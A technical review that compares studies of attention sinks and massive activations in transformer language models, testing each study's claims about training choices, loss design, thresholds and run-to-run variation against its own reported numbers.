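This makes sense if a sink needs a predictable vector. The oldest token in a window is the first one that a later token can attend to, but its vector varies because it has attended to earlier text. Being first in the window doesn't seem to be enough to make a token a sink.

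Small windows prevented sinks from forming, though part of this result could come from the measurement. In a 64-token test, only the first $w$ tokens can attend to the first one, so the average attention it receives can't exceed $w/64$. The usual threshold for a sink is 0.3, so with a window under 20 tokens the sink ratio would be zero whatever the model had learned. With a window of 32, the tokens that can attend to the first one would have to give it more than 60% of their attention on average to reach the threshold. Windows of 64 tokens or more don't have this limit.

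Training could also explain the effect. In a 2,048-token sequence with a window of 64, only 3% of tokens can attend to the first one. To have no effect at the other 97% of positions, a head must learn a method that doesn't rely on the first token, and it may then use that method everywhere. Peng and colleagues cite a similar pattern in models that alternate between windowed and full attention, where only the full-attention layers have sinks on the first token.

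### Dropping the early predictions

Sun and colleagues varied the range of positions that count towards the loss of their 7B model. The table lists all seven runs, with the approximate number of predictions per sequence calculated from the ranges.

| Positions in the loss | Predictions per sequence | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
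| 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (default) | 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 3,073 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 4,097 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,049 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 4,097 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum length has little effect on sinks as long as the loss includes the early positions, but the sink ratio drops sharply when the loss excludes them. Fewer predictions can't explain the drop, because the default run and the runs ending at 5,120 and 6,144 have almost the same number per sequence, yet their sink ratios are 46.0%, 8.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

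The number of predictions may still matter for the massive activations. Compared with the run from 2,048 to 6,144, the run from 2,048 to 4,096 has half as many predictions, a worse perplexity and a largest activation less than a quarter as large. The run with fewer predictions may be less far along in training. Perplexity is only a rough guide here, because the models have different context lengths and a longer context makes text easier to predict.

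Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. They observe that heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. In their view, the first token gives such a head an easy way to reduce the influence of distant text, and this becomes unnecessary when the model trains only on long contexts.

The result doesn't clearly support this explanation. A token at position 3,000 has far more distant text to ignore than a token at position 50, so if sinks help heads ignore distant text, they should be most useful at the positions that remain in the loss. Predicting a word at position 3,000 also depends heavily on the few words just before it.

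The broader idea that sinks switch heads off has better support. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that scaled its output according to the current token, the sink ratio fell to 6.4%. With a gate that had one learned setting for all tokens, the ratio was 41.3%. This difference shows that heads need to adjust their output to the input, but it doesn't show that the need arises only at short range.

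### Were the sinks gone or only out of view?

The collapse may partly reflect where Sun and colleagues looked for sinks. They report in their appendix that they "consistently" used a test length of 64 tokens for the sink ratio, but also that they cut the test text into chunks matching each model's context window, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. These statements are hard to reconcile for a model with a 4,096-token context.

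If the tests used 64 tokens throughout, they covered the last four models only at positions that never counted towards the loss. Training affects these positions indirectly, because later tokens use their keys and values. But nothing trains the model to predict well there, and a head's behaviour at position 50 may be a poor guide to its behaviour at position 3,000.

The difference could be large. Suppose a head gives the first token 5% of its attention at every position up to 1,023 and 90% at later positions. A 64-token test would find no sink, but over 4,096 tokens the first token receives an average of 69% of the head's attention, far above the threshold.

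The other rows weakly suggest that all the models were tested on text of the same length. A given model's sink ratio usually falls as the test text gets longer. If each model had been tested on text as long as its context window, the ratio might have dropped between the 256-token and 4,096-token models, but it rose slightly. However, longer training contexts could have strengthened the sinks enough to offset a drop.

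The sinks may also have moved or split up. A model with more than a thousand positions outside the loss resembles a prefix model with a very long prefix, and in the prefix experiment the sink could move. In a 64-token test, Sun and colleagues' measure doesn't count sinks after position 32. It also finds no sink if a head divides 90% of its attention equally among four tokens, because each receives only 22.5%. The first token keeps its structural advantages under the causal mask, so a moved or split sink is less likely here than in Gu and colleagues' experiment, but the ratio alone can't rule it out.

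The huge activations make it somewhat harder to believe that the model lost all its sinks. In standard models, heads rely on the massive activation to form sinks, so an activation of 38,470 would have little obvious use in a model without sinks. In Chen and colleagues' gradient account, massive activations damp the gradients that sinks collect, so losing most of the sinks should make the activations smaller. The huge activations fit this account much better if strong sinks remain after position 1,024.

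It is also unclear why the activation grows so much. One possibility is that the first token's output no longer has to predict anything. In a standard model, late blocks must cancel the massive activation so that the output layer can use the rest of the vector. A 1% error in the cancellation leaves 38 from an activation of 3,818, but 385 from one of 38,470. When the first token has nothing to predict, this error doesn't raise the loss, which removes one reason to keep the activation moderate.

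This is conjecture, and the first three rows of the table don't support it. The activation is larger at a maximum length of 256 than at 4,096 (5,411 against 3,818), even though the first token's prediction makes up sixteen times as much of the loss at 256, which should restrain the activation more.

Plotting attention to the first token against the position of the attending token would answer most of these questions and would require no new training if Sun and colleagues still have the models.

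### Longer contexts and mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what sinks are for. They argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much, which makes sinks more useful as contexts get longer.

Every attention block adds a mix of other tokens' value vectors to a token's vector. After many layers, the vectors of different tokens can become too similar for the model to distinguish. A head that attends mostly to a sink slows this mixing because the sink's value vector has a small norm, so the head adds very little.

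To make this precise, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change in token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$'s final vector after $L$ layers. They derive the limit

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le K^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{j,k} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{j,k} + \frac{\delta_{jk}}{H}$$

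A path is a sequence of tokens through which the change can travel, one step per layer. $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{j,k}$ is the attention that token $j$ gives to token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the number of heads. The term $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, and represents the token's own vector passing straight through. $K$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although they would change too.

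Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, so each receives 1.6%. If a sink receives 80%, the other 63 receive 0.3% each. A change that passes through this attention in one layer is then about five times weaker, and a change that passes through it in two layers is about 25 times weaker.

Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. They report that the Llama 3.1 models and their own pretraining runs confirm these predictions. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405B parameters, about 80% of heads have a strong sink.

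The formula explains the effect of depth better than that of context length. A head's attention weights add up to 1 however many tokens there are, so the values of $\bar\alpha$ for one token in one layer always add up to $H + 1/H$. Adding the limit over all $n$ input tokens therefore gives

$$K^L\left(H + \frac{1}{H}\right)^L$$

which doesn't depend on $n$. In a longer context, the average input token has a smaller possible effect, not a larger one. Longer contexts might still cause harmful mixing because more tokens contribute to each vector, but that needs a separate argument.

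Barbero and colleagues also tested the theory on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start-of-text token, which fits the theory. But removing a token that was always present in training can also disrupt the model's processing in other ways, so the missing sink may not account for the whole difference.

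Barbero and colleagues' prediction concerns the length of the training context, but Sun and colleagues got their most dramatic results by moving the position where the loss starts. Only their first three runs, which vary the maximum length, bear directly on the prediction, and they support it weakly. The sink ratio rises by 4.2 points from 256 to 1,024 tokens and is the same at 4,096.

Those three runs also give little support to the short-range explanation. Raising the maximum from 1,024 to 4,096 reduces the share of predictions in the first 1,024 positions from 100% to 25%, but the ratio doesn't fall. If short-range prediction causes sinks, a fairly small amount of it must be enough.

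### Removing the prediction at the start token

Peng and colleagues made a much smaller change to the loss. They dropped the prediction of the first real token after the start-of-text token, about one prediction in 2,000, and called the result the Transformer-Native LM (TNLM) loss. The model has to make this prediction from the start token alone, so the best it can do is learn how often each token comes first.

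One proposed explanation is that the start token's vector is shaped by two conflicting parts of the gradient, one that makes the token a better sink and one that makes it better at predicting the next token. Leaving that prediction out of the loss should therefore let the sink form sooner. The conflict could also explain why sinks form more slowly without a start token. The first position must then predict a different distribution for every token that might appear there, so the conflict lasts longer.

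By this logic, the TNLM loss should help most in models without a start token. Peng and colleagues tested it only in models with a start token, where the prediction is always the same and should be easy to learn.

The table compares the two losses in the 1.4B-parameter models after 20B training tokens, using sink thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4. It also gives the ratio for the upper 16 of the 24 layers.

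| Sink ratio at a peak rate of | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, threshold 0.3 | 54.11% | 67.97% | 33.24% |
| TNLM loss, threshold 0.3 | 50.56% | 54.92% | 57.31% |
| Standard loss, threshold 0.4 | 22.73% | 42.31% | 11.67% |
| TNLM loss, threshold 0.4 | 38.75% | 44.50% | 47.90% |
| Standard loss, upper 16 layers, threshold 0.3 | 70.99% | 81.57% | 42.76% |
| TNLM loss, upper 16 layers, threshold 0.3 | 69.74% | 75.14% | 77.09% |

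At the usual threshold, the TNLM loss produces more sinks only at the highest learning rate. Peng and colleagues treat the drop at 4 × 10⁻⁴ as an exception, although the sink ratio is also slightly lower at 3 × 10⁻⁴. They attribute the exception to where the sinks form, since the model trained at 4 × 10⁻⁴ has none before layer 6.

Late formation accounts for about half of the exception. At 4 × 10⁻⁴, the gap between the two losses is 13 points across all layers but still more than 6 points in the upper 16 layers.

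With a threshold of 0.4, the TNLM loss gives a higher sink ratio than the standard loss at all three learning rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, 31% of heads in the standard model give the first token between 30% and 40% of their attention on average, compared with 12% in the TNLM model. The TNLM model has slightly fewer heads above the 0.3 threshold, but its sinks tend to be stronger. Whether the TNLM loss raises or lowers the sink ratio at this learning rate depends on which threshold is used, and that choice is arbitrary.

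The differences may also be mostly noise. Peng and colleagues trained two standard models at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on 20B tokens with the same data and random seed. The only listed difference is that one has slightly wider feed-forward blocks (6,144 hidden units instead of 5,632), yet their sink ratios are 54.11% and 36.33%. If such a small change can shift the ratio by 18 points, a 13-point exception doesn't need a special explanation, and the 24-point gain at the highest learning rate is weaker evidence of a real effect than it seems.

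The results after 100B tokens are clearer, and they go against the idea that the TNLM loss promotes sinks. The sink ratio is 72.29% with the TNLM loss and 85.57% with the standard loss, and it is also lower with the TNLM loss at a threshold of 0.4. Almost all of the difference is in the lower layers. The ratios are 96.26% and 97.42% in the upper 16 layers, but work out to about 24% and 62% in the lowest 8. Dropping the prediction seems to make sinks start higher up in the network, which the gradient argument doesn't explain.

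Most sinks remain when the loss excludes only the first token's prediction, so that exclusion alone is unlikely to have caused sinks to collapse in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which dropped over a thousand predictions.

### Reserving channels for the first token

Force-sink Masking, the other method in the same paper, changes the model but not the loss. Peng and colleagues tested it alongside the TNLM loss, and it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't have to make the first token recognizable itself.

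The method reserves 16 of the 2,048 channels for the first token. Before every layer, it sets all other channels of the first token's vector to zero, and sets the reserved channels to zero for every other token:

$$h_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} m \odot h_t & \text{if } t = 1\\ (1-m)\odot h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the reserved channels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A standard model needs a massive activation to make the first token's other entries negligible after RMSNorm, whereas the mask sets them to zero directly. If the 16 remaining entries are equal in size, RMSNorm turns each into $\sqrt{2048/16} \approx 11.3$, whether they started at 1 or at 1,000.

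The masked models had more sinks than the standard ones at every learning rate. The gap was wider at a threshold of 0.4, where 61% to 69% of heads in the masked models had a sink, compared with 12% to 42% in the standard models. Yet the first token's vector was much shorter in the masked models. This is further evidence that strong sinks don't require massive activations when the model has another reliable way to identify the first token.

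Peng and colleagues argue that forming sinks earlier improves the model. After 20B tokens, masking raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.9 to 2.3 points. But a model with gated attention gained almost exactly as much with a sink ratio below 1%. The standard model also scored higher at 5 × 10⁻⁴ than at 4 × 10⁻⁴, although it had half as many sinks. The higher scores therefore don't seem to come from having more sinks.

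The gains also fade with more training. After 100B tokens, the standard model averaged 61.58, the gated model 61.56, the TNLM model 61.18 and the masked model 61.12. A version with 32 reserved channels reached 61.90. Peng and colleagues say that this version and the TNLM model consistently beat the standard model, but each scored above it at only two of the last three checkpoints and below it at the other.

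### Penalties on large activations

A loss can also discourage massive activations directly. A simple penalty might apply only to values above some limit $\tau$:

$$P = \sum_{t,j} \max(|h_{t,j}| - \tau,\, 0)^2$$

The loss is zero for values below $\tau$ and rises steeply above it. With $\tau = 100$, a value of 3,818 adds about 1,400 times as much loss as a value of 200.

Sun and colleagues cite two works on activation outliers. Nrusimha and colleagues (2024) used activation regularization to reduce the effect of outlier channels on quantization. *TWEO* (2025) is about preventing extreme outliers so that transformers can be trained in an 8-bit number format. Outlier channels differ from massive activations, so a penalty that works on one may not work as well on the other.

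Sinks would probably persist under a penalty on activation size, judging by related experiments. They persisted under both Force-sink Masking and the second normalization that Sun and colleagues added to each block's output. Both changed the architecture, though, whereas under a penalty the model would have to learn to form sinks with smaller activations without such a change.

The model could also reduce a penalty on absolute size by shrinking the whole residual stream, because RMSNorm makes predictions independent of the stream's overall scale. The ratio of the largest value to the median wouldn't change, so any test should report that ratio along with the sink ratio. A penalty on kurtosis would avoid this problem, because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale.

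### Masked and diffusion objectives

Language models can be trained on objectives other than next-token prediction. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. Diffusion language models typically start from heavily masked text and restore it over several steps, also with attention in both directions.

Attention sinks don't depend on next-token prediction. Gu and colleagues note that they also occur in BERT and in vision transformers. Barbero and colleagues point out that as early as 2019, before the term "attention sink" existed, researchers had described heads in BERT that effectively do nothing.

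Such models don't isolate the effect of the objective, because their attention mask is different too. When every token can attend to every other, the first token is no longer limited to attending to itself, and it is no longer the only token that all others can attend to. This makes the first position less distinctive, so an attention sink may instead form on a token the model can identify by its content, such as a separator.

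An experiment could isolate the effect of the objective by training two models with the same causal mask, one to fill in hidden words and the other to predict the next token. The first would fill in words less accurately than a model without the mask, because it couldn't use the text that follows them. But if its sinks still formed on the first token, the mask would explain their position better than the loss.

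## How far the studies agree

The studies agree that a higher learning rate (up to a point), moderate weight decay and longer training all give a model more attention sinks. They provide much less evidence about massive activations, mainly because few of them measured how these respond to training choices. The claim that a high sink ratio indicates healthy optimization holds in only some sets of runs.

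The table gives the direction of each effect. A dash means that no clear comparison is available.

| Training choice | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Studies | Model sizes | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher peak learning rate | More, then fewer at the highest rates | Larger, then smaller | Gu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | 60M; 7B; 1.4B | On the rise, but not on where it ends |
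| No learning-rate decay | More | Smaller | Sun and colleagues | 7B | One study |
| Longer training | More | Smaller in one study, still growing in another | Sun and colleagues; Peng and colleagues; Xu; *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* | 7B; 1.4B; about 1B; 14M to 12B | On sinks only |
| Larger batch, same number of steps | No clear change | – | Gu and colleagues | 60M | One study |
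| Moderate weight decay | More | Smaller | Gu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | 60M; 7B | On sinks; only one measured activations |
| Very strong weight decay | Almost none | – | Gu and colleagues | 60M | One study |
| β2 of 0.999 | Fewer | Smaller | Sun and colleagues | 7B | One study |
| SGD instead of Adam | Still form | First token's vector stays short | Guo and colleagues | Toy models | One study |
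| Adam in rotated axes | Slightly fewer, or no change | Smaller, or no change | Kaul and colleagues | 130M | One study; its two architectures differ |
| Muon plus architectural changes | Still form | None | Park and colleagues | 1.4B | One study, without a sink ratio |
| Very little unique text | Almost none | – | Gu and colleagues | 60M | One study |
| Same token first in every sequence | Many more | Form on a learned first token | Gu and colleagues; Barbero and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | 60M; 120M; 1.4B | Early on; the gain disappears with long training |
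| Loss without the early positions | Far fewer | Larger | Sun and colleagues | 7B | One study, perhaps a measurement effect |
| Loss without the start token's prediction | More or fewer | – | Peng and colleagues | 1.4B | One study; its runs differ |
| Longer maximum context | Little change in one study, stronger in another | Smaller | Sun and colleagues; Barbero and colleagues | 7B; 120M | Partly |

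Ten of the fifteen rows rest on one study. Longer training is the only row where more than one study tracked massive activations, and their results seem to conflict. So most statements about how training choices affect massive activations depend on the 7B runs of Sun and colleagues.

They concluded from those runs that the size of massive activations varies largely independently of the sink ratio, but two runs account for most of this independence. Across all ten runs in their optimizer experiments, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.30 (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the opposite order). It rises to 0.83 when the run that trained for twice as long and the run without weight decay are excluded. In the other eight runs, settings that gave more sinks also tended to give larger activations. Excluding two runs after seeing the results is not a fair test,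 but it does identify the runs in which the two measures diverge.

The optimizer experiments link Adam much more firmly to large activations than to sinks. Su and colleagues write in their survey that Adam produces activation spikes that closely align with the emergence of sinks. But Guo and colleagues found sinks in toy models trained with SGD, and Kaul and colleagues found that rotating Adam's axes changed sinks only slightly.

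### Sink ratio and optimization health

Sun and colleagues call the sink ratio a "robust proxy for optimization health" because poor settings lower it and favourable ones raise it. This is a side observation in a paper about architecture, and neither the preprint's abstract nor that of the ICML version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, mentions it.

The paper doesn't calculate a correlation, but its ten runs are enough for a rough one. With tied runs sharing an average rank, the rank correlation between better perplexity and a higher sink ratio is 0.74, which supports the claim fairly strongly.

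Nearly all the disagreement comes from the run with a constant learning rate after warm-up. It has the second-highest sink ratio, 56.8%, but its perplexity of 10.7 ties for second-worst. The correlation is 0.99 without this run. Sun and colleagues still call this setting favourable, which is circular if they do so because it produced more sinks.

That run's final perplexity may make it look less healthy than it was. A model's loss usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and this run never had that phase. Continuing it briefly with a falling learning rate would show whether it catches up with the others.

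The link between better loss and more sinks is weaker on the smaller testbed. Across the seven learning-rate runs of Gu and colleagues, the rank correlation is only 0.11. The run with the best loss, 3.67, has the second-lowest sink ratio, 6.29%. It used the lowest learning rate and trained for 80,000 steps, four times the default.

The sink ratio might still work as a proxy, but only when every run has the same training budget. The next table shows whether this holds.

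| Runs | Number | Same number of steps? | Rank correlation, better result with more sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, all optimizer runs | 10 | All but one | 0.74 |
| Sun and colleagues, without the longer run | 9 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Gu and colleagues, learning rate | 7 | No | 0.11 |
| Gu and colleagues, learning rate at 20,000 steps | 4 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Gu and colleagues, weight decay from 0 to 1.0 | 6 | Yes | −0.88 |
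| Gu and colleagues, all weight decay settings | 8 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Peng and colleagues, standard model, three learning rates | 3 | Yes | −0.50 |

(The last row uses average benchmark scores, the others loss or perplexity.)

The small model's learning-rate runs support the reply. At 20,000 steps, the four runs rank in the same order by loss and by sink ratio. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is encouraging but not strong evidence.

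In the weight decay runs, which all have equal budgets, models with more sinks tend to have worse loss when decay is between 0 and 1.0. Across all eight settings, more sinks correlate with better loss, but only because the two strongest decays ruin the model and remove its sinks.

The 1.4B models are also a problem for the reply. Peng and colleagues write that a higher sink ratio consistently goes with better benchmark scores in comparable settings, but among their standard models trained on 20B tokens, the one with the best average score has the fewest sinks. In models they trained on the same number of tokens with and without a start-of-text token, adding the token more than tripled the sink ratio, yet the averages over six benchmarks work out to 51.2 with it and 51.4 without it.

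Comparisons of released models are also inconclusive. Gu and colleagues compared sink ratios with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Models in the OPT family had stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size, but about the same accuracy. Gu and colleagues write in their appendix that sinks and accuracy both rise with size within a family, but in their main text that only Pythia shows a clear trend in sinks. The sink ratios for LLaMA2 fit the main text better, since they fall slightly from 92.47% at 7B to 91.69% at 13B.

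The sink ratio can track optimization when only the learning rate varies, over a moderate range and at a fixed budget, but it doesn't work as a general measure of health. Developers also have little need for it, because they can measure the loss directly.

### Variation between single runs

Most of the sink ratios in these comparisons each come from a single training run, so it's hard to know how large a difference has to be before it exceeds the random variation between runs.

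*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* trained each model with three random seeds and separates variation between seeds from the uncertainty in testing a single trained model. Testing on more text reduces only the testing uncertainty. A sink ratio from one run could therefore be measured precisely and still depend heavily on the seed.

Loss varies very little between seeds, at least with Adam. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports a validation loss of 3.11 for all four seeds of a 130M-parameter model trained with Adam. The sink ratio could still vary between seeds.

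In the 60M testbed, the three weakest weight decay settings of Gu and colleagues gave almost the same sink ratio, so small disturbances during training evidently don't change the result much there. But these runs probably shared their starting weights and data order, both of which a new seed would change. The 1.4B models appear more sensitive, since a slightly wider feed-forward block changed the sink ratio by 18 points.

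Noise could explain some results more easily than others. In the 7B learning-rate experiment, the sink ratio rises smoothly and then falls across five settings, which is unlikely to happen through random variation alone. The same paper's weight decay result compares only two runs, with a gap of 12 points. That result is more believable because sinks also became more common in the small model when weight decay rose from 0 to 0.1. No second source similarly supports weight decay's threefold effect on the largest activation.

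### Thresholds and the position of the sink

The effect of raising the usual cut-off of 0.3 depends on how long the model has been trained. In the standard 1.4B model of Peng and colleagues, raising it to 0.4 cuts the ratio from 54.11% to 22.73% after 20B tokens, but only from 85.57% to 81.34% after 100B tokens. Evidently, many heads in the 20B-token model are close to the cut-off, while most heads in the 100B-token model are well past it.

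This is awkward because researchers often stop such experiments early to save money, which is when the ratio depends most on the cut-off.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) had a similar problem when excluding sink heads from an analysis of checkpoints. The paper first considered counting heads in which every token gives most weight to the first position, but this missed heads that were still turning into sinks. It instead excluded any head whose attention to the first position increased for every token between two checkpoints. When comparing training recipes, plotting the whole distribution of attention to the sink would avoid having to choose a cut-off.

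Gu and colleagues count only first-token sinks, while Sun and colleagues also accept sinks at later positions. This difference probably matters little for learning rate and weight decay, since nothing suggests that they move the sink. It could matter a great deal for changes to the data or the loss, because some of those do move it.

The choice of measure probably doesn't explain why the 7B baseline has so many more sinks than the 60M one, because a 1B model measured only at the first token comes close to the 7B figure.

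### The same change in two testbeds

Both main studies also changed parts of the architecture, and two of these experiments overlap. Comparing the overlapping experiments helps check how well results carry over from one testbed to the other.

Replacing the SwiGLU feed-forward block with an older design, GeLU, lowered the small model's sink ratio from 18.18% to 14.76%, a drop of fewer than three of its 80 heads, which may be noise. In the 7B model, the same change raised the ratio from 46.0% to 69.3%, an increase of about 240 of its 1,024 heads, with no change in perplexity.

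Both studies also tested dividing a fixed total width among fewer, larger attention heads. Sun and colleagues found that the ratio rose steadily from 11.0% with 8 dimensions per head to 52.1% with 256, and they call head dimension the dominant architectural factor. Gu and colleagues found no trend, with ratios of 18.18%, 10.68%, 12.95% and 19.50% for 8, 4, 2 and 1 heads per layer.

These results may be compatible. The small model's heads had between 96 and 768 dimensions, while most of the rise in the 7B model came below 64 dimensions. The small model's figures also become coarser as the number of heads falls. With one head per layer, it has only ten heads, so each accounts for 10 percentage points.

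Some of the disagreement is about wording. When Gu and colleagues say that a choice doesn't affect the emergence of sinks, they mean that sinks still form. They say this about position encoding, although the sink ratio ranges from 18.18% to 35.53% across the methods they tried. Sun and colleagues would probably call that a large effect.

### Changing one setting at a time

The controlled experiments usually change one setting and keep the others at values chosen for the baseline. This isolates the effect of that setting, but that effect may depend on the other settings.

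The effect of weight decay on loss differs between studies. In the small model of Gu and colleagues, a decay of 0.5 gives a clearly worse loss than no decay, 3.80 against 3.72. In the 130M model of *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, the same decay gives a slightly better loss than none, 3.106 against 3.112, even though the peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-3}$ makes decay shrink the weights 7.5 times as fast per step at the peak as in the small model. Whether a decay of 0.5 is too strong therefore depends on the training recipe, and the decay that produces the most sinks may depend on it too.

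Work on optimizers usually handles this by tuning. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned its optimizers on short runs and found that, for most of them, the best learning rate still held when training grew from 2.1B to 16.8B tokens. This suggests that retuning the learning rate in a sink experiment need not take much compute. The same benchmark found that weight decays of 0.5 and above can change the final loss considerably, so retuning is especially important at those settings.

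A factorial design, which varies two settings together and tests every combination, would go further. Learning rate and weight decay are the obvious pair to test, because AdamW shrinks weights at a rate that depends on their product. Training the small model at rates of $4\times10^{-4}$ and $8\times10^{-4}$, each with decays of 0.05 and 0.1, would take four runs, or twelve with three seeds per combination. The higher rate with the lower decay has the same shrinkage as the default run, so comparing those two would isolate the effect of step size. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for attention sinks.

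### What the settings can't do

Gu and colleagues varied both settings, though not in every combination, for a model with sigmoid attention, where the attention weights don't have to add up to 1. The table compares these runs with softmax runs at the same settings, assuming the sigmoid runs also had 20,000 steps.

| Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Sink ratio, sigmoid | Loss, sigmoid | Sink ratio, softmax | Loss, softmax |
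|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0.64% | 3.77 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.44% | 3.70 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.18% | 3.76 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 | 0.30% | 4.06 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.36% | 4.08 | 2.90% | 3.92 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.81% | 3.68 | – | – |

The sigmoid model's sink ratio stays between 0.18% and 0.81%, less than the equivalent of one head, while the softmax model's ranges from 2.90% to 41.08%. A weight decay of 0.5 gives the softmax model its highest ratio and the sigmoid model its lowest. Learning rate and weight decay therefore seem to strengthen or weaken a tendency to form sinks that comes from the attention mechanism, but not to create that tendency by themselves.

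Sigmoid attention has a slightly lower loss than softmax attention at the default settings but a higher loss at the lowest learning rate and at a weight decay of 1.0, so it may need more careful tuning. With 1B parameters, it lowered the sink ratio from 45.11% to 2.46% but raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

An architectural change can also reduce sinks without removing the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) trained models with 152M parameters on 20B tokens, comparing softmax, sigmoid and a softmax model that normalizes the output of each head. The normalization substantially reduced sinks.

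The line between architecture and training settings is less sharp than it looks. Gu and colleagues also trained softmax models whose attention weights add up to $\alpha$ instead of 1. Multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ has the same effect on the output as multiplying the head's output matrix $W_O$ by $\alpha$. They show that under AdamW this is equivalent to ordinary attention in which $W_O$ starts at $\alpha$ times its usual size and trains with its own settings:

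$$\eta' = \alpha\eta, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \gamma' = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

The learning rate shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ because the matrix itself is smaller, and the decay coefficient grows so that the product $\eta\gamma$ stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the output matrix starts at a fifth of its normal size and has a fifth of the learning rate. The sink ratio then falls from 18.18% to 9.41%, and the loss is 3.72 instead of 3.73. (The ratio must refer to the attention weights before scaling, because the scaled ones could never average more than 0.2.)

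Starting one kind of matrix smaller and training it more slowly can therefore halve the number of sinks without raising the loss. This is also a counterexample to the health claim at a fixed budget. But the effect has a limit. The ratio is 3.59% at $\alpha = 0.1$, with a loss of 3.76, and rises back to 4.53% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Even the lowest of these ratios is about eight times the sigmoid model's 0.44% at the default settings.
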